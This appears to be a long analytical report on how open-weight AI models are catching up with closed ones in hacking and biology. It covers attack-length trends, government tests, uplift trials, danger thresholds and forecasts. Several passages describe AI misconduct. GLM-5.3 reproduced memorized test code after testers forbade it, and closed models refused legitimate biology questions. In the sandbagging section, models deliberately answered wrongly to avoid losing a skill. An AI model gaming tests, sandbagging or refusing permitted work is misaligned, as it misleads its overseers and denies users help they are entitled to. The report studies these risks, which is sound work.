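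Suppose the length of attack a closed model can carry out doubles every five months, and open models follow exactly five months behind. Length is measured in the hours an expert would need, and the starting values are invented.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 5 months |
| 5 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 5 months |
| 10 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 5 months |
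| 15 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 5 months |

If an expert needed eight hours to break into a typical small firm, open models would become able to do it in month 10, even with the lag constant throughout.

A doubling time of five months is close to what AISI has measured. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute tracks the length of task a model can finish with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. After a year, an open model that stays six months behind would handle tasks 2.8 times as long at the slower rate, or 5.9 times as long at the faster rate.

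Faster progress also means that the same lag leaves a bigger difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every eight months, a closed model six months ahead can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open-weight model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the ratio is 2.4. Defenders with early access to closed models would then have a larger advantage, but it would last no longer than before.

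The actual record for 2026 looks much like the table. In June the best open model typically stalled a third of the way through an undefended network. In July an open model got through that network once in ten tries. By November people could download one that sometimes got through a network with antivirus software and sensible settings. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Those closed models include the two that completed Zero Energy.

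### Why the scores are lower bounds, and on what

All of these government tests used unmodified open models. AISI says its July results probably underestimate the models' capabilities slightly because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Removing refusals would have changed little, since the models rarely refused, but further training, better agent tools or larger token budgets could raise the scores. On AISI's older ranges, the strongest models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit.

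A published score is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could make the model do on that test. The model might succeed less often against a real organization, because the tests also make some things too easy. AISI says that its December results do not necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. Causing mass death would also take much more than reliably breaking into a small company. It would require an attack on something like a power grid or a water supply, and probably on many at once.

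Memorization can also raise scores. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had memorized much of the public code used to test it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code recalled from training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced such code even when the testers explicitly forbade it. A model that remembers the original version of a program can spot a planted flaw without being able to find new ones. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, so it may not greatly distort comparisons between open and closed models, but it makes both look better at finding flaws than they are.

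Irregular's attack scenarios are harder to pass from memory. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

### Recorded attacks

There is much less public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models than of tests. In one of the clearest cases, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that government officials had been emailed malware called LameHug, which used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder model to write the commands it ran. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model probably added little, because the commands were simple enough for the attackers to have written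 in advance. The attackers also used the model through Hugging Face's hosting service rather than running a private copy, which gave Hugging Face at least a chance to notice the misuse.

Another apparent case turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the prototype, which it described as the first ransomware driven by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

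The best-documented campaigns in which AI did much of the hacking used Claude, a closed model whose usage records Anthropic could read. Nobody has such records for a model on a private server. Investigators can sometimes find traces on the victim's machines, as CERT-UA did, but an attacker who runs the model elsewhere and sends only ordinary commands may leave no sign that AI was involved. The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

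Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its launch brought no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and a developer watching for abuse, so its uneventful launch is only weak evidence about the risk from an unguarded model of the same strength. Downloadable models at that level have been out for only a few months.

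In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the blogger joshuasaxe181906 expects private models to matter because hacking is an economy, with brokers who sell access and markets for tools. No single task holds back most of that economy, but an agent that helps a little with every task could change it considerably, even if it never finds a new flaw in Chrome. Tests of exploit-building would largely fail to measure that help.

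Defenders have also used open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the closed American models it tried first refused to help. The breach involved OpenAI's closed models.

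## Biological risk: from test scores to what people can do

Researchers have no equivalent of a simulated network for biological weapons, because a realistic test would mean asking people to make a weapon. They instead measure things that are easier to test, such as whether a model can answer hard questions about viruses, and infer from the results what an attacker could do.

That argument depends on uplift, the measured improvement in what people achieve at a task when they have the model. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and another only the baseline, usually an ordinary internet connection. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 17% succeed with it. The uplift can be reported as 12 percentage points, a 3.4-fold increase in the success rate, or an odds ratio of 3.9 (the odds are successes divided by failures). Ratios can sound alarming even when hardly anyone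 succeeds, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 is a fourfold increase.

Getting from a test score to a danger to the public takes four claims:

1. The model answers hard questions about laboratory biology correctly.
2. A novice who has the model answers them better too.
3. The same novice does better with real equipment and living cells.
4. The improvement is large enough for a harmful project to succeed, including getting the materials, working in secret and using the result against people.

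The evidence gets thinner down the list. Models plainly can answer the questions, while no ethical experiment could test a whole project.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone guessing would be right about once in 15 tries with four statements and once in 1,023 with ten.

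METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Open models now do very well too. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, ran 13 open models on the 107 questions that don't require images in the newest version of the test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, and Kimi K3 50.5%. Human experts scored 21.1%. With so few questions, the standard error on a score near 50% is about five points, so these scores don't reliably rank the models.

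The best closed models are not far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio included questions with images and left out any that the model refused, whereas Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers. Still, open models seem closer to the frontier here than in hacking.

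The experts' low score may understate how useful they are in practice. A virologist who judges six of seven statements correctly gets nothing for that question, but would probably be quite useful to a colleague with a failed experiment. Beating the experts also no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 open models beat the experts' 31%, including gpt-oss-120b, which was more than a year old. Kimi K3 did no better on the VCT than its predecessor K2.6, although K3 is clearly stronger overall.

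Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The baseline is a world that already has those models, so a model can more than double the experts' score and still be rated "Limited" if similar models do too. Reflection also cautions that the VCT doesn't measure whether a model would help with something harmful, whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory, or how much better a user would do with its help.

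### Novices with AI on paper

Early studies found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. RAND, an American research organization, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

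In a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did the long coding tasks, each either with or without AI.

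AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its original level. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which beat the experts' average of 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

AI made no measurable difference on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper it was based on, and they suspect this provided the internet group with what the AI would otherwise have supplied. The result is weak evidence, because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals also affected the task. But if their suspicion is right, much of the uplift on written problems comes from finding and understanding the right source.

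Models working alone often outscored novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The novices evidently didn't always know when to trust a model's answer. That problem matters less for tasks done on paper as agents become able to do more of them without a person, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

The study has weaknesses. Ten people is a very small sample for the written tests, and some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so the internet group may not have tried very hard. But the effect is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

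### Novices with AI in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects laboratory work, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modeled virus production, using a harmless virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

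The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, and five of the 76 without it. AI looks much less helpful by this measure than by its test scores.

| Task | Setting | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | On paper | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | On paper | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells | Laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
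| All three core tasks | Laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rows for work on paper give average scores, and the laboratory rows give the share of people who succeeded.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters to more than doubling it. Before the trial, Active Site had assumed that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology, whose forecasts were 12% and 27% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). All these estimates were too high. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of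 success.

The other measures mostly favored AI. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That gain is modest for one task, but a project is a series of tasks, and gains can multiply. If someone needed to complete five such tasks, and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would be 5.8 times as high. With the low and high ends of the interval in place of 1.42, the result ranges from a fifth of the original chance to more than 120 times it. This calculation is too simple, because someone who is good at one task is probably good at the next and no probability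 can exceed 100%. But it shows how little the trial can establish about a long project.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text, may explain the disappointing result. Some of the trial's findings fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, those with AI lost some faith in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

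The participants' notebooks suggest another explanation, which is that many people's plans could not have worked. In one task they had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and then join them. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked which materials people used and found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

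| | People | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently had the right materials | 56 | 21% |
| Had a workable plan | 29 | 41% |

The 41% is probably somewhat too high for everyone, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. But if it held for all 60 people, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. Models had often given wrong advice on the part of the task that required no hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They did not run a new laboratory trial with novices, so how much better people would do with the newer models is still a guess.

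The newest models still seem to be poor at some of what an experienced scientist does. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Single-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. The test is small, comes from a company that works on this problem, and grades agents against what the laboratory chose, which may not have been the only sensible choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may miss.

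GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real effects. Participants had a stocked laboratory and no reason to hide, advantages a real attacker might lack. But they had only eight weeks, and they couldn't study at home or ask a friend for help.

### No open-weight model in the main trials

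The Massachusetts trial blocked all models except closed ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues name only closed models, though they also mention "a range of other models". The best evidence about uplift therefore does not directly show how much uplift open-weight models provide.

Active Site's trial used closed models, but it is still a reasonable guide to what open ones can do. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers on its participants' models, which made them more like models a person would run privately. The open models of late 2026 are also stronger in general than the closed ones in the trial. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores slightly above GPT-5, which participants had only for the last two weeks. So unless open models are unusually bad at coaching beginners, someone who downloads one today should get at least as much help as those participants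 did, and probably better advice.

Trials like this are too slow to serve as a warning. This one began in June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking had scored higher on Epoch's index than o3, one of the main models participants used. GovAI recommends running a trial about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. It says the main obstacle is finding people who can run the studies well, more than finding money.

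Testing only novices may also miss the people who matter most. Somebody with a few years of training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and may already have access to a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the AI system CRISPR-GPT. That was legitimate science, but it shows AI helping people with some training to do physical work. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, though it expects these studies to be substantially harder to design.

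### Willingness to answer

A model's knowledge of biology helps a user only if the model answers their questions. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their public safeguards in place, and the open models as someone would run them privately, with no added safeguards.

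CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Its test measures compliance and detail, so a long, confident, wrong answer can score as high as a correct one. Wrong answers would make an attacker's work harder, as they did for the novices in Massachusetts. GLM-5.2's high VCT score suggests that many of its answers were correct, but the VCT excludes the most hazardous subjects by design, so the score is not conclusive.

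Because users can remove an open model's refusals, the result is most informative about casual users who run the model without modifying it. Those who try common tricks for getting around refusals might get less information, since CAISI found that these tricks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

Open models' greater willingness to answer can be useful, because most people who ask about viruses have good reasons. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, citing biosecurity. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered it, and a specialist rated both answers above an older Claude model's. This was a single question on a personal blog, but frustration with such refusals seems common. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using AI agents to fact-check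 a review of biosecurity research and giving up after nearly every model refused. If closed models refuse biologists' questions, some biologists will move to open ones, so a rise in the use of open models for sensitive biology will be weak evidence that more attackers are using them.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept every test score above and still think the danger is small. Their first argument is that the work requires hands-on skill. More than nine in ten participants in the Massachusetts trial failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, even though someone else had paid for the laboratory. The trial also left out getting the materials and setting up a place to work, and a language model can't deliver packages or keep neighbors from becoming suspicious. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that novices could do a complete project alone.

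Also, few people would attempt a biological attack. An attacker has to want to kill strangers indiscriminately, persist through months of failure and keep the plan from anyone who would report it. Most people with the skills have careers and no wish to do this. States have the skills and the money, but they have to fear retaliation, and an open model adds less to what they can do because they already employ experts.

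The history of attempts is reassuring too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. It killed no one that investigators know of, and then turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who would have had little need for an AI model's help.

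The weakest part of this case is the assumption that people without hands-on skill will fail. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They work at SecureBio, which focuses on biological risk, and may be inclined towards this view, but the trial partly supports them. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it.

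The historical record is also short. If 20 groups had tried and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Those failures also came before AI advice was available. A group that failed because of a technical mistake might now succeed if an AI model could spot the mistake, though a group that failed because it lacked materials would probably fail again.

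### Rare attacks with very large death tolls

The main reply to the sceptics is that a successful attack, though unlikely, could still account for most of the expected harm, because an infectious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that three kinds of attack are possible.

| Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
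|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |

One of the three kinds of attack will almost certainly not happen this year, but it accounts for 90% of the expected deaths. If AI made it 1.42 times as likely, that would add 420 expected deaths a year, nearly four times the expected deaths from the other two kinds combined. In most years nobody would see any difference, so a year without such an attack after an open release is poor evidence that the release was safe.

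The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If that last probability were 1 in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 10 a year, the same as for the small attacks. A sceptic who thinks the obstacles make a mass-casualty attack practically impossible for anyone but a state can accept the method and still reject the conclusion. None of the trials can show whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million is closer to the truth, because they measure how much AI changes a novice's success at a task, not how likely a disaster was to begin with.

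The disagreement matters less for deciding what to protect. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that found cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state program. Withholding information becomes much harder once a capable model's weights are public. Controls on materials still work no matter which models people have downloaded, so prevention depends more on them with each stronger open model.

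## Danger thresholds and the difficulty of forecasting when open models will cross them

Developers have to decide whether to publish each model, even though nobody can measure how likely a biological attack is to succeed. Several have written danger thresholds into their rules. A danger threshold is a capability level at which a developer or government judges that a model should be released only with strong safeguards, or not at all. Thresholds are based on how much help a model gives, which testers can at least try to measure.

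A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covered models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

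The definitions are close but differ in scope. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. A model that gave good help in the laboratory but poor advice about everything afterward might therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's. Neither definition includes a number, so two careful readers could disagree about whether raising novices' success rate from 5% to 10% was "meaningful".

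### What "cannot rule out" meant in 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. The company did not claim that Opus 4 was dangerous.

This can happen even when test results look reassuring. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks. Suppose a company had promised to add safeguards if more than 10% of novices could succeed with its model. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so the company could not rule out that its model exceeded the limit. To rule that out, it would need at least twice as many participants, succeeding at the same rate.

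The phrase "cannot rule out" also leaves the probability unspecified. One company might use it when it thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another when it thinks the chance is 80%, so outsiders could not tell the two cases apart from the wording.

The ambiguity also makes forecasts hard to score. In December 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) opened a question on whether OpenAI would report a model with a CBRN score of High or above by the end of 2025. Nine forecasters put the chance at 40%. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A forecaster who had said "yes" was right about OpenAI's label, but it remained unknown whether the model had crossed the threshold.

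### The same capability without safeguards

Anthropic could sell Opus 4 despite its doubts because it could still monitor and block users, controls that the developer of an open model gives up. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that nearly all the defenses proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also depend on attackers not having the weights.

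How much this matters depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Suppose 100 people a year would get dangerous help from an unguarded model. If safeguards stop 95 of them, publishing the same model would multiply the number who get help by 20, from five to 100. If safeguards stop only half, publishing it would double the number. A company that believes its safeguards work well should therefore be especially reluctant to see the same capability published.

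The risk from a published model also has to stay acceptable for years, while users keep improving the model. So it makes sense to judge an open model by its capability ceiling, with a margin for later improvement, rather than apply the closed-model threshold to its launch-day scores.

### The simple forecast

The easiest way to predict when an open model will cross a threshold is to take the date when a closed model crossed it and add the lag between closed and open models. Suppose that Claude Opus 4 did cross the CBRN threshold when it came out in May 2025.

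| Open–closed lag | Forecast date for an open model |
|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2025 |
| 7 months | December 2025 |
| 10 months | March 2026 |

All of these dates have passed. If the assumption is right and the lag in biology is no longer than ten months, people have been able to download a model that crosses the danger threshold since March 2026 at the latest. Open models' high scores on virology questions are consistent with that, but don't establish it.

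Now suppose, using invented probabilities throughout, that there is only a 50% chance that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. There is a 30% chance that the first closed model to cross it came six months later, and a 20% chance that it came a year later. The seven-month lag has a probability of 50%, and the other two lags have 25% each.

| By the end of | Chance an open model has crossed, if Opus 4 certainly had | Chance if Opus 4 may not have |
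|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 25% | 12.5% |
| December 2025 | 75% | 37.5% |
| March 2026 | 100% | 57.5% |
| June 2026 | 100% | 72.5% |
| September 2026 | 100% | 85% |
| December 2026 | 100% | 95% |
| March 2027 | 100% | 100% |

Uncertainty about the closed model widens the range of possible dates from six months to eighteen. Better evidence about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would narrow that range much more than a more precise measurement of the lag, which would help little. A realistic forecast would also leave some chance that no closed model has crossed the threshold yet, so the last column would stay below 100%.

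The forecast also assumes that an open model crosses the danger threshold on the day it is released. But someone could take an older model past the threshold by training it further. Z.ai, for example, built the much stronger GLM-5.3 by further training the same base it had used for GLM-5.2. If someone did this privately, there would be no release date to forecast.

### Uneven abilities

Open models' lag in general ability can be a very poor guide to their lag in a specific dangerous skill. Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence but never gained full control of a program in CAISI's exploit-building tests. A forecast based on its overall rank would have greatly overestimated its hacking ability.

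The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model. This explanation for K3's weakness in hacking is speculative, since Moonshot might simply have put less effort into that skill. If it is right, developers who train on a closed model's answers won't get examples of the dangerous tasks it refuses, and open models will trail closed ones by longer in dangerous skills than in ordinary ones.

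For biology, the general lag might instead make a threshold look further away than it is, because open models seem closer to the frontier on virology questions than in hacking. But a model usually needs several abilities at once to cross a threshold for real-world help. If it knows a great deal of virology but can't tell what a confused beginner has done wrong, its poor teaching may keep it below the threshold, and no virology test would show that.

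### Sudden jumps

AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured between closed and open models in hacking did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps by closed ones. A past lag shows how long open developers took to copy earlier advances, and the next advance might be easier or much harder to copy.

Open models went from failing to build exploits to building them well in the few weeks between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A trend line through the earlier open models would have given little reason to expect this.

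Some jumps in capability look sudden but come from gradual, fairly small improvements in reliability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on its simulated networks, therefore gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks. Step counts would not have given much warning of a skill that one developer trained deliberately and others had neglected.

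### Tests that models pass too easily

Developers use written tests to rule out danger because these tests are quick and cheap. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to give useful guidance on it. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a model can answer every question correctly and still be little help to a beginner. Once all the strong models outscore the experts, a test can no longer show whether any of them is safe or dangerous.

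As written tests saturate, developers have to rely on laboratory trials, which take so long that the models may be out of date when the results appear. Companies will probably say more often, and for longer, that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. A forecaster who treats a high test score as proof of a crossing is likely to be too early, while one who waits for a laboratory trial may be late by a generation of models.

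### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might refuse a request it would otherwise accept, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that high scores would lead their developers to remove the skill. The researchers had planted that information, so the experiments showed that models can sandbag but not how often they do so unprompted.

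For misuse thresholds, the danger is that a developer releases a model because it scored low, and a user later brings out the ability it had hidden. Training the model on the task before testing it helps, because a model that has held back will often show what it can do after a little training. Developers of open models have a particular reason to do this, since users will be able to train the model too. The problem is worse for loss-of-control thresholds, because testers need to know what a model would choose to do as well as what it can do.

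Outsiders can examine an open model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. Most can do this only after the developer has published the weights and can no longer withdraw them.

### Closed models that nobody outside has seen

The simple forecast starts from the day a closed model crosses the threshold, but the public may not learn about the crossing until months later. AISI treats Claude Mythos 5 as the closed frontier in June 2026, although it notes that Anthropic has a more capable model.

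Most estimates measure the lag between public releases, so they are useful for forecasting only if companies keep their models private for about as long as before. Suppose a closed developer normally releases a model two months after finishing it, and an open model matches it five months later, seven months after the closed model was finished. If the closed developer instead waits six months and open developers keep to their usual pace, the open model arrives one month after the closed release. If it waits eight months, the open model comes out first and could be the first model over the threshold that the public hears about.

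Secrecy might also slow open developers down by leaving them nothing to distill. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Forecasters can at least ask closed developers when their models finished training, since those dates would be more useful here than launch dates.

### Attackers whom nobody has counted

A threshold describes what one person could do with a model, but the danger to everyone else also depends on how many people try. If an unguarded model raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, ten attempts would probably all still fail, while a thousand would produce one success on average.

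| Attempts per year | Annual chance of a successful attack before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The same model could be a small worry or an emergency depending on how many people try to use it for an attack, and testing the model can't show how many will. Intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts, but they can't count plots that nobody discovers. The number can also change after a release. One widely reported attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings sometimes do, and make a two-year-old model more dangerous without any change to the model itself.

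Attackers' skills also matter. Ten people with a few years of laboratory training might be a greater threat than a thousand beginners, yet both companies define their thresholds around people with little experience. Estimates of such risks vary widely. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, the median answer was 0.3%. A quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

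### Lambert's forecast about an open Mythos

In May 2026, Nathan Lambert made one of the clearest public predictions about open models, writing in Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* that he did not expect "an open-weights Mythos this year". Lambert, who had spoken to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, thought they were short of resources and had no immediate way to train on the scale of the large American companies. He also thought richer firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance were more cautious about safety. He cited an Epoch AI estimate that Google had about 25% of AI computing power, OpenAI and Meta 11% each, and Anthropic 6%, all far more than any Chinese laboratory had.

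By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI then found comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Lambert was writing about the earlier Mythos Preview, so Kimi had apparently matched a model at least as new as the one he meant.

The result doesn't fully refute Lambert's forecast. AISI did so few runs that it could have missed a fairly large difference, and Martin reports that none of the networks had human defenders. Lambert also called Mythos an achievement in software engineering, and AISI did not test ordinary software work. But he named cybersecurity as one of the two fields in which Mythos mattered most, and defenders are worried about parity there. His forecast looks wrong about when an open model could carry out long attacks like those of Mythos, but it could still be right about when one will match Mythos in all areas.

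His May prediction was less careful than the reasoning behind it. In April, he had estimated on Interconnects that the delay would be 6 to 18 months, which left room for this outcome. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis's account suggests it may have, that range runs from August 2026 to August 2027, and more than a third of it falls in 2026. He had also been more optimistic about open models keeping up in narrow coding skills than in general work, and said he didn't know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos.

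His point about resources has held up less well. Moonshot unveiled the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 within two months. If the US government's allegation about banned Nvidia chips is true, the laboratories had more computing power than outsiders could see, which is hard for any forecaster to allow for.

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, before AISI published its comparison. He wrote that "Black October", a burst of disclosures of critical software flaws, was when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures are poor evidence for or against his earlier view of open models, because on their own they don't show whether open or closed models found the flaws, and defenders disclose flaws too.

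### The 2027 estimate from Britain's cyber agency

Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers today's closed frontier "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". It is too early to tell whether that forecast is right, but the simple method shows how specific it is. Counting from mid-November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, lags of four, seven and ten months would have open models catching up to that frontier in March, June and September 2027. Any lag between about six weeks and thirteen months would make the forecast correct.

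This is therefore a fairly safe estimate. But it gives no month, and the difference between March and December matters most to someone replacing old hospital computers. It also doesn't define "available", so people may disagree next year about whether it came true, just as they can about Lambert's. One reader could be satisfied when an open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra on a few simulated networks, while another might wait until it also matches Astra at finding new flaws.

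### What forecasters expected in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

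| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
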